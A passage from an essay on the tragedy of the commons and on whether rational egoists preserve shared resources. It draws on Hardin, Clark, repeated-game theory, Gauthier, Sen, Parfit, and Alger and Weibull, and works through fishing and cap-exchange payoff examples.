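Hardin also thinks appeals to conscience harm the people who hear them. A man asked to hold back hears that others will condemn him openly if he refuses, but he suspects they will secretly think him a simpleton if he agrees, since they can keep taking from the shared resource. Hardin connects this "double bind" with a theory about the causes of schizophrenia that psychiatrists have since largely abandoned. His objection to voluntary restraint doesn't depend on that theory, because asking for volunteers leaves the most to those who refuse.

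Hardin's own remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. Nobody relies on a bank robber's sense of responsibility to stop him from treating the bank as a commons. Coercion can also moderate behaviour without banning it. At a parking meter, for example, a driver can stay as long as she likes, but staying all day is expensive. Hardin thinks people accept compulsory taxes, though they grumble about them, because they see that voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience.

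In a later entry for Econlib, an online economics library, Hardin describes how a single person who is "no angel" spoils an unmanaged commons. That person first gains at the angels' expense, and then some of the angels notice they are losing and start taking what they can before others get it. On this account, most people hold back as long as others do, so they are not egoists, and they need coercion mainly to protect them from the few who would not hold back.

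Egoists could also agree to be coerced. Each of the ten herdsmen is better off by 2 under a ban on extra cows than if everyone adds one, so each has a selfish reason to vote for the ban. But, as with Kant's devils, each would rather someone else drafted the rule, campaigned for it and confronted the first man to break it.

Hardin (1982), in *Discriminating Altruisms*, comes close to admitting this. He says that people often have to act together to bring self-interest into line with the public interest, and that they will agree to the necessary changes only if many of them care about something beyond their *immediate* self-interest. His two examples are posterity and a person's future self, which he calls a sort of "other" because its interests can conflict with those of the present self. A prudent egoist already looks after her future self, so she might support a rule that protects the pasture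 for thirty years, but she has no such reason to protect it for posterity.

Hardin also reprinted a sceptical reply that Beryl Crowe had published in 1969. Crowe argued that agreed coercion works only if people share a standard for comparing what they value, can agree on coercion that will be effective, and have administrators who will protect the commons. He doubted all three. To explain his doubts about administrators, he described how regulatory agencies tend to decline. A public outcry leads to the creation of an agency, but the public then loses interest. The industry keeps up its pressure until the agency serves it, and eventually the agency recruits its administrators from the industry. Hardin had acknowledged that administrators must themselves be watched, but he left others to invent ways of keeping them honest.

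Thirty years after the essay, Hardin (1998) accepted in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that he and Lloyd had analysed only unmanaged commons, where people feel free to help themselves. Judging by his critics, he wrote, his most serious mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". A managed commons might succeed or fail depending on the details, but he still thought overuse made ruin inevitable in an unmanaged one.

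Frischmann and colleagues think that Hardin confused commons with open access, where nobody controls who takes what. People in medieval England and many other places managed commons successfully for long periods, and Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing how such communities do it. Hardin's herdsmen can't do the same because they never talk to each other in his story. Karpoff (2021) objects to Hardin's emphasis on coercive regulation and prefers the earlier property-rights analysis by Gordon and other economists.

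### An owner with no rivals

In 1973 Clark showed that giving fish a single owner may not stop overfishing. A sole owner bears all the damage she does, so Lloyd's calculation doesn't apply to her. But if she wants only profit, she may still do best by killing every animal she owns.

Take a stock worth 100 that grows by 5 per cent a year, with money in the bank earning 10 per cent, and ignore the cost of harvesting. The owner can harvest 4.76 now, leaving 95.24, which grows back to 100 by next year. If she does this every year, the present value of her harvests is

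4.76 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 4.76 × 11, or about 52.

If she sells the whole stock today, she gets 100. With that in the bank at 10 per cent, she can draw 9.09 every year for ever, starting today, which is nearly twice what the living stock would have given her. A strict rational egoist, who cares as much about her income at eighty as about her income now, would therefore sell.

Clark's actual result takes harvesting costs into account and rests on two conditions:

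- The price must cover the cost of catching even the last animals.
- The discount rate must be sufficiently high compared with the fastest rate at which the stock can grow. More than twice that rate is always enough.

The factor of two comes from the cost of hunting. If each animal costs the same to catch however many there are, extermination pays as soon as the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. But animals usually cost less to catch when they are plentiful, which gives the owner another reason to leave some alive, so it takes a higher discount rate to make killing them all worthwhile. Slow-breeding animals such as the blue whale are most at risk because many other investments grow faster.

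Later economists disagreed about how often these conditions hold. Sinn (1982) criticised a model in which slow growth alone was enough to make extinction profitable. He argued that even very slow-growing populations should survive once the model includes what he calls Gordon's postulate, because nobody makes money by hunting down the last few animals if they are expensive enough to find.

The size of the stock matters too. The example assumes that the owner could sell everything at today's price, but selling a whole stock of fish at once would lower the price. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied cases where benefits do not rise in proportion to the harvest. They found that an interest rate above the growth rate makes extinction optimal only when the stock is already small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable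 Resources*, considered populations that cannot recover once they fall below a minimum size. If such a stock starts out small enough, the owner does best to harvest it to extinction at any interest rate.

Clark's owner judges her own interests correctly. She has perfect foresight, no rivals and complete control, and she destroys the whales because she would rather have the money. Other people may badly want whales to exist, but this affects her decision only if they can pay her or stop her. Private ownership makes her bear the cost of lost harvests, but not the loss to people who value whales without buying them.

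### When the same people meet again

Lloyd's herdsman makes a single decision about one cow. Real herdsmen meet their neighbours again the next year, and those neighbours may treat them according to what they did the year before. Game theorists analyse this as a repeated game.

Suppose Rose and Bill have new caps to exchange every week. Each gives as long as both have always given, and after any breach each keeps for ever. Let *d* be the discount factor from one week to the next. If Rose gives, she gets 2 every week, which is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*). If she keeps, she gets 3 this week and 1 in every later week, which is worth 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Giving is at least as good when

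2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. Rose gains 1 once by keeping, then loses 1 every week after that. With a discount factor of 1/2, the later losses are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, equal to her gain.

An egoist who isn't impatient discounts future benefits only for the chance that the exchanges will end. She will therefore give if there is at least an even chance each week of another exchange. This requires little patience and no concern for Bill.

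She also has reason to believe Bill's threat. After a breach, each expects the other to keep, and keeping is then the best reply, so neither gains by relenting first. But both would gain by agreeing to forget the breach and start again. If Rose expects Bill to agree to that, his threat will not deter her.

The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. It applies when players repeat a game with no known end and all see what the others do. If the players are patient enough, an outcome can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game whenever it gives every player, on average, more than she could secure if the others did their worst. James Friedman proved a version in 1971 in which players threaten to return to the equilibrium of the single game if anyone deviates. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger version in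 1986, with a technical condition for games of three or more players.

The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Bill might give every week while Rose keeps her cap every third week. She then averages about 2.33 and he about 1.33. He can secure only 1 by refusing to take part, so this can also be an equilibrium if both are patient enough. Repetition can make an egoist keep to an arrangement that is bad for the people she deals with.

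Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other in a tournament. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Axelrod published the results and held a larger tournament, which Tit for Tat also won. It never scores more than its opponent in any match, but does well overall by getting many other programs to cooperate. A different set of entrants might have produced a different winner. Tit for Tat also depends on being able to punish one opponent at a time, whereas a fisher who responds to a neighbour's overfishing by overfishing herself punishes everyone on the lake.

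### A lake with several fishers

A shared lake differs from the weekly exchange because what people take this year affects how much there is next year. Suppose the lake holds 100 fish, and whatever people leave doubles by the next year, up to 100. If *n* fishers take 50 between them, the other 50 grow back to 100, so the fishers can take 50 again every year. Each gets 50/*n* a year, worth (50/*n*)/(1 − *d*) in total.

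One of them could take her share and then grab the 50 that remain. She would get 50/*n* + 50 this year and nothing afterwards, because the lake would be empty. Restraint is at least as good for her when

(50/*n*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 50/*n* + 50.

Dividing by 50/*n* gives 1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1 + *n*, so *d* must be at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Fishers | Yearly share of each | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays | Highest yearly chance of leaving the lake at which restraint pays |
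|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 2/3 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5/6 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | about 0.99 | 1 in 101 |

The last column applies to an egoist who discounts only for the chance that she will die or move away. If she has a 1 in 50 chance each year of doing either, her discount factor is 0.98. She can be relied on to keep to her share in a lake with five fishers, but not in one with a hundred, where emptying the lake would bring her as much as a hundred years of her ordinary share. The single fisher in the top row is Clark's owner. Her fish double each year, so she leaves them in the water unless a fish now is worth more to her than two next year.

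A fisher gains less by taking only some of the remaining fish than by taking all of them, if the others would respond to either by emptying the lake the following year. So restraint is an equilibrium if all five fishers have discount factors of at least 5/6.

Collapse is also an equilibrium. If everyone else is trying to take every fish they can, any fish that one fisher leaves in the water will be taken by the others, so her best reply is to take as much as she can, however patient she is. With a discount factor of 0.9, five fishers who hold back can each expect harvests worth 100 in total, while five who race to empty the lake get 20 each. All five may understand this and still join the race, because none of them can stop it alone.

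Repetition has therefore turned a problem like the exchange of caps into one more like the stag hunt. What an egoist does depends on what she expects of the others. For simplicity, suppose the other four will either all hold back or all grab. If she holds back, she gets 100 when they do too and 10 when they don't. If she grabs, she gets 60 when they hold back and 20, an equal share, when they don't. Holding back is better if she thinks the chance that they will hold back is above 1 in 5.

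One in five is a low requirement, but rationality alone doesn't guarantee that it will be met. She can infer from the others' intelligence and patience that they could keep the lake going, but not that they expect one another to do so. A shared history, a promise or a visible rule might give them that expectation, but none of these comes from the calculation itself.

### Fishing without threats

In the lake example, everyone responds to a breach by emptying the lake. Economists have also asked what selfish users do when nobody threatens anybody. They call the result a stationary equilibrium because each user's catch depends only on the current stock, not on what anyone did in earlier years.

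A model that David Levhari and Leonard Mirman published in 1980 shows how this works. In a simple version, the stock is measured as a fraction of its unfished level, and whatever the countries leave grows to its square root, so 0.25 becomes 0.5. Each country gains the same benefit every time its catch doubles. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single manager acting for all the countries would leave 45 per cent of the stock each year, and the stock would settle at 45 per cent of its unfished level. Two countries fishing selfishly would leave 29 per cent, and the stock would settle at 29 per cent. With five countries, it would settle at about 14 per cent, and their combined catch would be slightly under half of the single manager's.

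These countries overfish badly but never wipe out the fish. Each leaves some because it will want fish next year, even though its rivals will take part of what it leaves. But the model's assumptions make extinction unlikely, because very small stocks multiply quickly and a country with no catch suffers an unlimited loss. In Clark's model, by contrast, whales breed slowly and their owner can live on her savings when there is no catch.

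Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) summarise how later work extended this result in *Draining the Energy Commons*. In 1993, Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram analysed stationary equilibria of dynamic commons more generally and showed that selfish users may do worse than they could have done together, even if they do not deplete the resource at every discount factor. Gerhard Sorger found in 1998 that depletion does occur if users are impatient enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed a renewable energy reserve for testing language models and calculated how four self-interested users would manage it. The users sustained the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 and depleted it at lower values.

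Hardin's conclusion that ruin is inevitable in an unmanaged commons is therefore too strong. An egoist who will need the resource later has some reason to preserve it, even without rules, threats or goodwill. But she usually leaves less than would be best for the group, and the stock may not survive if it grows slowly or she cares little about later years.

Copeland and Taylor's *Trade tragedy and the commons* sorts countries along similar lines. Hardin economies have many users with short lives, slow-growing resources and governments with little power to punish, and they always end up with open access in practice. Governments in Ostrom economies have enough power to preserve some of the surplus. In Clark economies, high resource prices lead to the best possible management, but low prices still lead to open access. High prices have the opposite effect in Gordon's fishery, where nobody can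 keep the extra boats out.

### Last rounds, hidden catches and irreversible losses

The folk theorem assumes that the game has no known end. Suppose instead that Rose and Bill know they will exchange caps exactly ten times. In the tenth week there are no later exchanges to protect, so both keep. In the ninth week each knows that the other will keep next time whatever happens, so both keep then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so both keep from the first week on.

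The same thing happens to the lake if everyone knows that engineers will drain it in ten years. In the last year, the five fishers take everything. A fish left in the water the year before would become two, but all five would share them, so the fisher who left it would get back only two-fifths of a fish. She therefore takes it, and the others do the same. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the lake is empty by the end of the first.

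This argument requires the players to be certain that they are all egoists. In 1982 David Kreps and three colleagues showed that a small doubt can change the result. If Bill might be the sort of person who always returns cooperation, Rose has a reason to cooperate until near the end to keep his cooperation. A selfish Bill then has a reason to act like that sort of person. A few people who really do reciprocate may therefore lead many egoists to cooperate, although the egoists will still defect when the end is close enough.

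One person can also reach a last round while the game continues for everybody else. A fisher who knows this is her final season gains nothing by leaving fish for next year. Hobbes's reply to the Fool fails for a dying man for the same reason.

The theorem also assumes that everyone sees what everyone else does. Suppose one of the five fishers secretly takes one extra fish, and the next year the lake holds 98 fish instead of 100. If the group blames the weather, it will reduce its catch by 2 to let the stock recover. Her share of that reduction is 0.4, so she still gains 0.6 overall. If all five do the same, each gains 1 and loses 2. The arrangement still prevents anyone from emptying the lake, but the fishers face a smaller version of the herdsmen's problem.

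Hume's knave would take the fish. The others could try to deter him by punishing everybody after any poor year, but then they would also punish honest people for bad weather. If they overlook small shortfalls, he can keep his thefts small enough to pass for bad luck. Game theorists have extended the folk theorem to some cases where players see only imperfect signs of what others did, but the signs have to be informative enough, and cooperation may sometimes break down even when nobody has cheated.

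Irreversible losses create a different difficulty. When Bill keeps his cap, Rose can punish him by withholding hers next week, and they can resume exchanging later. But once someone takes the last fish, the other fishers have nothing left to withhold, so the only penalty they can threaten her with is the loss of her own future share. With five fishers, she loses 10 a year and the others together lose 40, which an egoist ignores. Losing the 10 won't stop her if she can sell the fish and invest the money at a good enough return, as Clark's owner does.

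Some choices are made only once. If a landowner can profit by draining the lake for farmland, there are no earlier rounds to build up trust, and the other fishers can't use the lake to punish her afterwards. They may be able to punish her in another way, such as through a court or a boycott. If they can't, her decision is the same as in a single prisoner's dilemma, and her patience makes no difference unless she wants the fish herself.

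Mistakes also matter more with a lake than in the weekly exchange. Players who accidentally defect in the exchange can apologise and resume if their strategies allow it, but a lake may not recover from one accident. That risk affects even people who would never lapse themselves. An egoist with a discount factor of 0.86 would hold back if her four neighbours were perfectly reliable. If each neighbour has a 1 per cent chance every year of a lapse that empties the lake, her effective discount factor falls to about 0.826, just below the 5/6 (about 0.833) she needs, and she does better to empty the lake first.

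## Whether reason itself requires moral restraint (1967–2016)

In each of these calculations, the egoist spares the fish only when doing so benefits her. From the 1960s on, several philosophers and economists asked whether a fully rational person would calculate like this. If clear thinking sometimes led people to hold back even when it left them worse off, a fisher who emptied the lake would be making a mistake, and we might be able to rely on a more intelligent fisher to avoid it.

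### Gauthier's answer to Baier

In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), the philosopher Kurt Baier argued that moral rules exist to overrule self-interest wherever everyone would suffer if everyone followed it. He concluded that each person has good reason to treat moral reasons as stronger than self-interest, because people are better off in a society that does so.

Replying in "Morality and Advantage" (1967), David Gauthier agreed that everyone gains if everyone accepts a morality, and that some people must then do things that are bad for them. But he denied that this gives any one person a selfish reason to accept it. His example is a disarmament pact between two nations. Each would rather both keep the pact than both break it, but each would do best by secretly breaking it while the other keeps it. Similarly, Baier's argument shows that Rose and Bill do better if both give their caps than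 if both keep them, but Rose can choose only what to do with her own.

Gauthier acknowledged that trustworthy people have an advantage, because they can make agreements that nobody would offer to someone known to break them for personal gain. But someone who remains wholly prudent can't get this advantage, since she would break an agreement whenever doing so benefited her. He concluded that anyone who wants a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one, but he had changed his mind by 1986.

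### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen questioned whether self-interest should be the standard of rational choice. He began with Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general. He thought the typical man of his century was "an impure egoist", and he defended the principle mainly for war and trade. According to Sen, later economists kept the assumption partly because they were asking whether selfish behaviour could produce the general good, an old abstract question whose premise is that people are selfish.

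Sen distinguished two ways concern for others can affect what a person does. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) brings together the main passages. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since a person who is pleased by others' pleasure can pursue her own pleasure by helping them.

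In one of his illustrations, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. The second asks which he would have taken, and when the first says the small one, the second points out that he got it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should, while still wanting the large one.

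To tell sympathy from commitment, Sen asks whether the person would have made the same choice if she had expected it to leave her worse off than another available option. If so, she acted from commitment, even if the choice happens to be the best one for her. On Peacock's reading, sympathy in Sen's sense requires knowing how the other person is faring. A fisher who shares a lake will never know how people born after her death are faring, so she can't take sympathetic pleasure in their welfare, but she can be committed to leaving them some fish.

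Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out the three assumptions that Sen separated within the idea of self-interest:

- A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances.
- Her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- Her choices depend only on pursuing her own goals.

Sympathy requires economists to give up only the first assumption, and some have done so. Sen objected most to the third. In a collection introduced by Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Philip Pettit replied that Sen's objection is hard to make sense of, because anyone who acts intentionally seems to be pursuing some goal of her own. Pettit could accept that commitment changes a person's goals, but not that it makes her act on something other than her goals. Either way, an agent whose goals include leaving the fish alone is not an egoist,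 so the dispute makes little difference to whether she can be trusted.

In a passage quoted in Philosophy Etc's *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economic theory gives each person a single preference ordering, which is supposed to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" and that the purely economic man is "close to being a social moron". Sen proposed that people can also rank their own rankings. For example, a fisher who wants a bigger catch may judge that it would be better to want it less.

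This failing may be a lack of intelligence in the textbook economic man, but Hume's sensible knave draws all of Sen's distinctions between what he wants, what is good for others and what people think he ought to do, and he still falsifies his logbook. Osmani describes rationality, in Sen's broad sense, as subjecting one's choices and goals to reasoned scrutiny, and grants that someone might still choose pure self-interest after doing so carefully. So Sen's account allows a rational person to make sacrifices but doesn't require it.

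Commitment doesn't always protect a commons either. Sen says in his closing paragraphs, reproduced in Bayesian Heresy's *Rational Fools* (2007), that many commitments are to a group, such as a class or a community, rather than to everyone, and that rejecting egoism does not make people "excessively noble". A skipper committed to his own village may take more fish than he needs for himself so that the next village gets less.

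### Parfit on self-defeating theories

In the first part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit examined whether self-interest refutes itself, since people who all pursue it can all end up worse off. The self-interest theory, as he calls it, is a form of rational egoism in which each person's ultimate aim is for her own life to go as well as possible. He calls a theory self-defeating when people's attempts to achieve its aims cause those aims to be achieved less well.

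The theory can be *indirectly* self-defeating for one person. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who cares above all about the quality of her books and works until she collapses from exhaustion. If she stopped whenever she thought more work would be bad for her, her books would be worse and she would find her life boring. She is better off not always trying to do what is best for her. In a second example, a man whose car has broken down in the desert promises to reward a passing driver once they reach his home. He can't lie convincingly, and by then paying would only cost him money. If he never does what he expects to be worse for him, the driver will know he won't pay and will leave him there.

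Parfit does not think such cases refute the self-interest theory. The aim is still for the person's life to go as well as possible, and she may achieve this better by becoming someone who works too hard or keeps promises even when doing so is worse for her. If she could change her character in that way, then according to the theory she should.

The theory can also be *directly* self-defeating for a group, when everyone follows it successfully and each person then achieves their aim less well than if nobody had. The exchange of caps is one case, and Parfit mentions fishermen on an overfished sea as another. He says such cases do not refute the theory either, because the theory is about what each individual has reason to do and is not a code for groups. Rose follows it successfully, because Bill's decision, not her own, leaves her worse off.

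Parfit judges ordinary morality more harshly. A morality is meant for everyone, so he thinks it is a serious fault if people achieve its aims less well when they all follow it. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one. If both put their own child first, as ordinary morality seems to require, both children suffer the larger harm. He concludes that morality needs revising so that parents in this position do what is best for all their children together. Two fishers who each overfish to feed their families may face the same problem, though neither is selfish.

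In the second part of the book, Parfit does reject the self-interest theory, but for a different reason. A rational egoist must care equally about every part of her life, however distant, but need not care about anyone else. Parfit thinks that if she can ask why she should make sacrifices for other people, she can also ask why she should make them now for herself in thirty years. His argument weakens the case that egoism is the only rational way to live. But it gives the egoist no reason to spare the lake, and she might care less about her own future catch if she accepted it.

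Parfit also listed changes of motive that would solve dilemmas involving many people. People might become trustworthy, reluctant to free-ride, more altruistic, or Kantian, doing only what they could rationally want everyone to do. Gauthier tried to show that an egoist has a selfish reason to become trustworthy.

### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever will be best for her, given what she expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to do her part in a joint arrangement, even when she could gain by cheating, provided that:

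- she expects enough of the others to do their part;
- she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated;
- the arrangement is close to fair.

Gauthier measures fairness by how much each person concedes. Suppose Rose and Bill exchange caps every week, as before. If both always keep their caps, each gets 1. Either could get at most 2.5 on average without leaving the other worse off than that, a possible gain of 1.5. If both always give, each gets 2 and concedes a third of the possible gain. If Rose keeps every third week while Bill always gives, which the folk theorem allows, she concedes about 11 per cent and Bill about 78 per cent. Gauthier's principle is to choose the arrangement in which the largest concession is as small as possible, which here is the equal exchange.

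He then asks which disposition a person would choose for her own benefit. The example is a single exchange of caps between strangers, where *r* is the share of people who are constrained. Two constrained people who meet recognise each other with probability *p* and both give. Otherwise both keep. A constrained person who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for her own kind with probability *q*. She then gives while he keeps, so she gets 0 and he gets 3. If she doesn't make this mistake, both keep. Two straightforward people always keep.

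If nobody ever gave, everyone would get 1. A constrained person gains 1 when she cooperates with someone like herself, and loses 1 when someone exploits her, so on average she gets

1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward person gains 2 each time he exploits a constrained one, so he gets

1 + 2*rq*.

Constraint pays when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

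*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of people who are constrained | *p*/*q* must be above |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 2.01 |
| 50 per cent | 3 |
| 20 per cent | 6 |
| 10 per cent | 11 |
| 1 per cent | 101 |

When half the population is constrained, constrained people must recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward ones fool them. Constraint is never advantageous if people can't read each other at all, because *p* and *q* are then equal, and always advantageous if they can read each other perfectly, because *q* is then zero. Gauthier assumed that people are in between, or "translucent". Even when almost everyone is constrained, the ratio of *p* to *q* must be above 2, so judging character slightly better than chance is not enough.

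Whether constraint benefits a person also depends on how many others are constrained. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, it does so only when more than a third of the population is already constrained. Below that share, an egoist who chose her character by this calculation would stay as she is, although she could see that everyone would be better off if they all changed.

The required ratio rises with the payoff for keeping while the other person gives. If that payoff were 11 instead of 3, and half the population were constrained, the required ratio would be 11. A disposition that benefits people in small exchanges could therefore harm someone who expects to be able to sell a whole fish stock.

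### Seeming, doing and bargaining

Hobbes's Fool would say that it is better to seem constrained than to be constrained. Gauthier replies that translucent people can't reliably keep up the pretence, and that constrained people have good reason to get better at detecting it. This may be true of most people, but a gifted liar can base the calculation on his own success rate. With *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.2 and half the population constrained, constrained people average 1.3 and ordinary straightforward people 1.2. A straightforward person who fools constrained people more than three times in ten averages more than they do. If cleverer people make better liars, Gauthier's argument gives the cleverest egoists the least reason to change.

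Another objection concerns the moment of choice. Suppose an egoist has become constrained, and Bill has already sent her his blue cap. Nothing she does now can affect whether he trusted her, and she would gain 1 by keeping the red one. Gauthier answers that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit had already attacked that principle in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, two people share an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The victim makes himself into someone who always ignores threats and lets this be known, which is sensible because it makes threats pointless. But the bully forgets this and threatens him anyway, to get a coconut. If the victim ignores the threat, both will die. Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to ignore it, although it was rational to become someone who would.

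Gauthier moved some way towards this view in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), where he argued that a person should carry out a plan only if she still expects to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. That condition spares the man with the coconut. Under it, Rose should also send her cap, since she ends up with 2 by keeping her word and would have had 1 if she had never given it. But an egoist can reply that, although keeping her word is better for her than never having given it, breaking it is better still. The game theorist Ken Binmore made a related objection to Gauthier's original argument. He said that if people could commit themselves to a disposition and show it to others, they would be playing a different game with an additional move, and analysing that game would not tell anyone how to play the prisoner's dilemma.

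In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such a game for players who each submit a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. If Rose's program gives when Bill's is identical to it and keeps otherwise, Bill does best to submit the same program, and both get 2. Recognition is perfect, and neither player can reconsider after the other has cooperated. People don't have these advantages, at least not to the same degree.

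By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing the rational person as any kind of maximiser. In "Twenty-Five On" he argued that rational people who interact look for an outcome that is fair and can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off. If that is what rationality means, the egoist is irrational. But he had originally set out to persuade her from her own idea of rationality, and she doesn't have to accept his new one.

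Even if every reply succeeds, Gauthier's argument protects only those who have something to offer. He accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes animals, the unborn and people too severely disabled to contribute. He argues that each generation still has reason to leave the next enough to continue cooperating on fair terms, because the young cooperate with the old and will later cooperate with people younger still, and so on indefinitely. This may protect a fish stock that would collapse within twenty years, because people alive now could object. It works less well against a poison that does no harm for two centuries, because the people it will harm can't bargain with those who release it, and everyone in between can agree to ignore it.

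### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Parfit's Kantians universalise, so they don't need to recognise anybody. Two economists turned a partial version of universalisation into a formula, in work that they began publishing in 2013. Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, describe a person who gives some weight to her actual payoff and some to the payoff she would get if others did the same as her. Let π(*x*, *y*) be her payoff when she does *x* and the other person does *y*. With a weight *k* between 0 and 1, she maximises

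(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*).

At *k* = 0 she is an egoist. At *k* = 1 she considers only what would happen if the other person did as she does. In the exchange of caps, her scores are as follows:

| | If Bill gives | If Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives** | (1 − *k*) × 2 + *k* × 2 = 2 | (1 − *k*) × 0 + *k* × 2 = 2*k* |
| **Rose keeps** | (1 − *k*) × 3 + *k* × 1 = 3 − 2*k* | (1 − *k*) × 1 + *k* × 1 = 1 |

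If Bill gives, giving scores higher when 2 > 3 − 2*k*. If he keeps, giving scores higher when 2*k* > 1. Both conditions simplify to *k* > 1/2, so above that value giving is Rose's dominant choice. This differs from the argument about an exact replica, who will choose whatever Rose chooses, because Rose doesn't believe that Bill will copy her. She knows that her choice won't affect his, but she still gives weight to the hypothetical case.

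Altruism has the same threshold in this game, since Rose gives if she counts Bill's welfare as worth more than half her own. The two motives lead to different choices when one person's act makes almost no difference, as with the cans of rubbish in the lake, because only universalising gives her a reason to hold back. Alger and Weibull apply this to consumers whose purchases damage the environment. Each knows her purchases have no perceptible effect, but any positive *k* makes her buy somewhat less of the harmful product. Telling her how much damage everyone's purchases do together may change her behaviour, whereas an egoist would ignore the information.

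But a large group doesn't by itself make altruism useless. In the herdsmen example, an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner and does damage of 3 in total. The total is still 3 however many people share it, so an altruist who values each neighbour's welfare at more than a third of his own will not add the cow. The same value of *k* is enough for the universaliser. Altruism fails in large groups when the total effect of one person's act becomes negligible.

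Universalising also limits free-riding. In one of the essay's examples, people contribute to a shared project whose benefit grows with the square root of total contributions, while each person's cost grows with the square of her own contribution. In a group of 1,000, egoists contribute 1 per cent of the ideal amount, people with *k* at 0.1 contribute about 22 per cent, and people with *k* at 0.5 contribute about 63 per cent. The last two figures hardly fall in larger groups.

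Universalising can do harm when other people don't join in. Suppose two people each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently, and everyone in a country is used to choosing B. An egoist or an altruist who visits will choose B. A visitor with *k* above one half will choose A because it would be better if everyone did, but she and her partner will both get 0. (The essay puts this threshold at one third, but its formula gives one half.) Holding back is just as futile when everyone else is rapidly depleting a lake.

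In an earlier draft, Alger and Weibull explain that they call the motive moral because the person considers how good an action would be if others did it too, rather than its actual effect on the others present. But both terms in the formula are her own payoffs, so she gives no direct weight to anybody else's welfare. That matters less when everyone is in the same position, as the model assumes, than when the people affected are not yet born. A fisher who asks what would happen if everyone alive emptied the lake in old age may find that she would come to no harm. To see the harm, she has to imagine that earlier generations had done it too, but the formula doesn't specify which group to imagine.

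### Why universalisers might evolve

Alger and Weibull also asked what motives natural selection would favour. In their model, people meet in groups of fixed size and don't know one another's motives. Those whose motives bring them higher material payoffs become more common. A motive is stable if people who have it do better than any rare newcomers with a different one.

The result depends on whether players tend to meet others of their own kind. In the caps example, let *a* be the chance that a rare newcomer's partner is a newcomer of the same kind. If everyone else keeps, they get about 1 each. Newcomers who give get 2 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*a*, so they spread if *a* is above one half. If everyone else gives, they get about 2 each. Newcomers who keep get 1 when they meet each other and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*a*, so they die out if *a* is above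 one half. Rose did the same sums with *k*, but *a* is a real chance of meeting someone similar rather than a weight on an imagined case.

In general, a universaliser whose *k* equals *a* is stable, and any motive leading to different behaviour is not. Pure self-interest is unstable whenever like meets like more often than it would by chance. This happens if people tend to meet relatives, neighbours or people of similar background, and values spread through the same channels. Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximisers, they don't have to recognise each other. For a trait that siblings inherit from one parent or the other, *a* is exactly one half, which is the threshold for exchanging caps. Between strangers, *a* may be close to zero, in which case the evolved person keeps her cap.

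Later research has complicated the result. In 2017 Jonathan Newton showed that it fails if the tendency to meet similar people can evolve. In 2020 Alger, Weibull and Laurent Lehmann studied small groups connected by migration and sometimes by conflict. The motives that survived combined self-interest, universalising and a concern for how well others do, which could take the form of spite.

The original result, if right, would explain why many people are not egoists, but it would not show that egoists reason badly. The model describes which motives spread, and an egoist who understood it perfectly would have no reason to raise her own *k*. People who already have some of this motive could still use intelligence to apply it well, because applying it requires working out what everyone's acts would do together.

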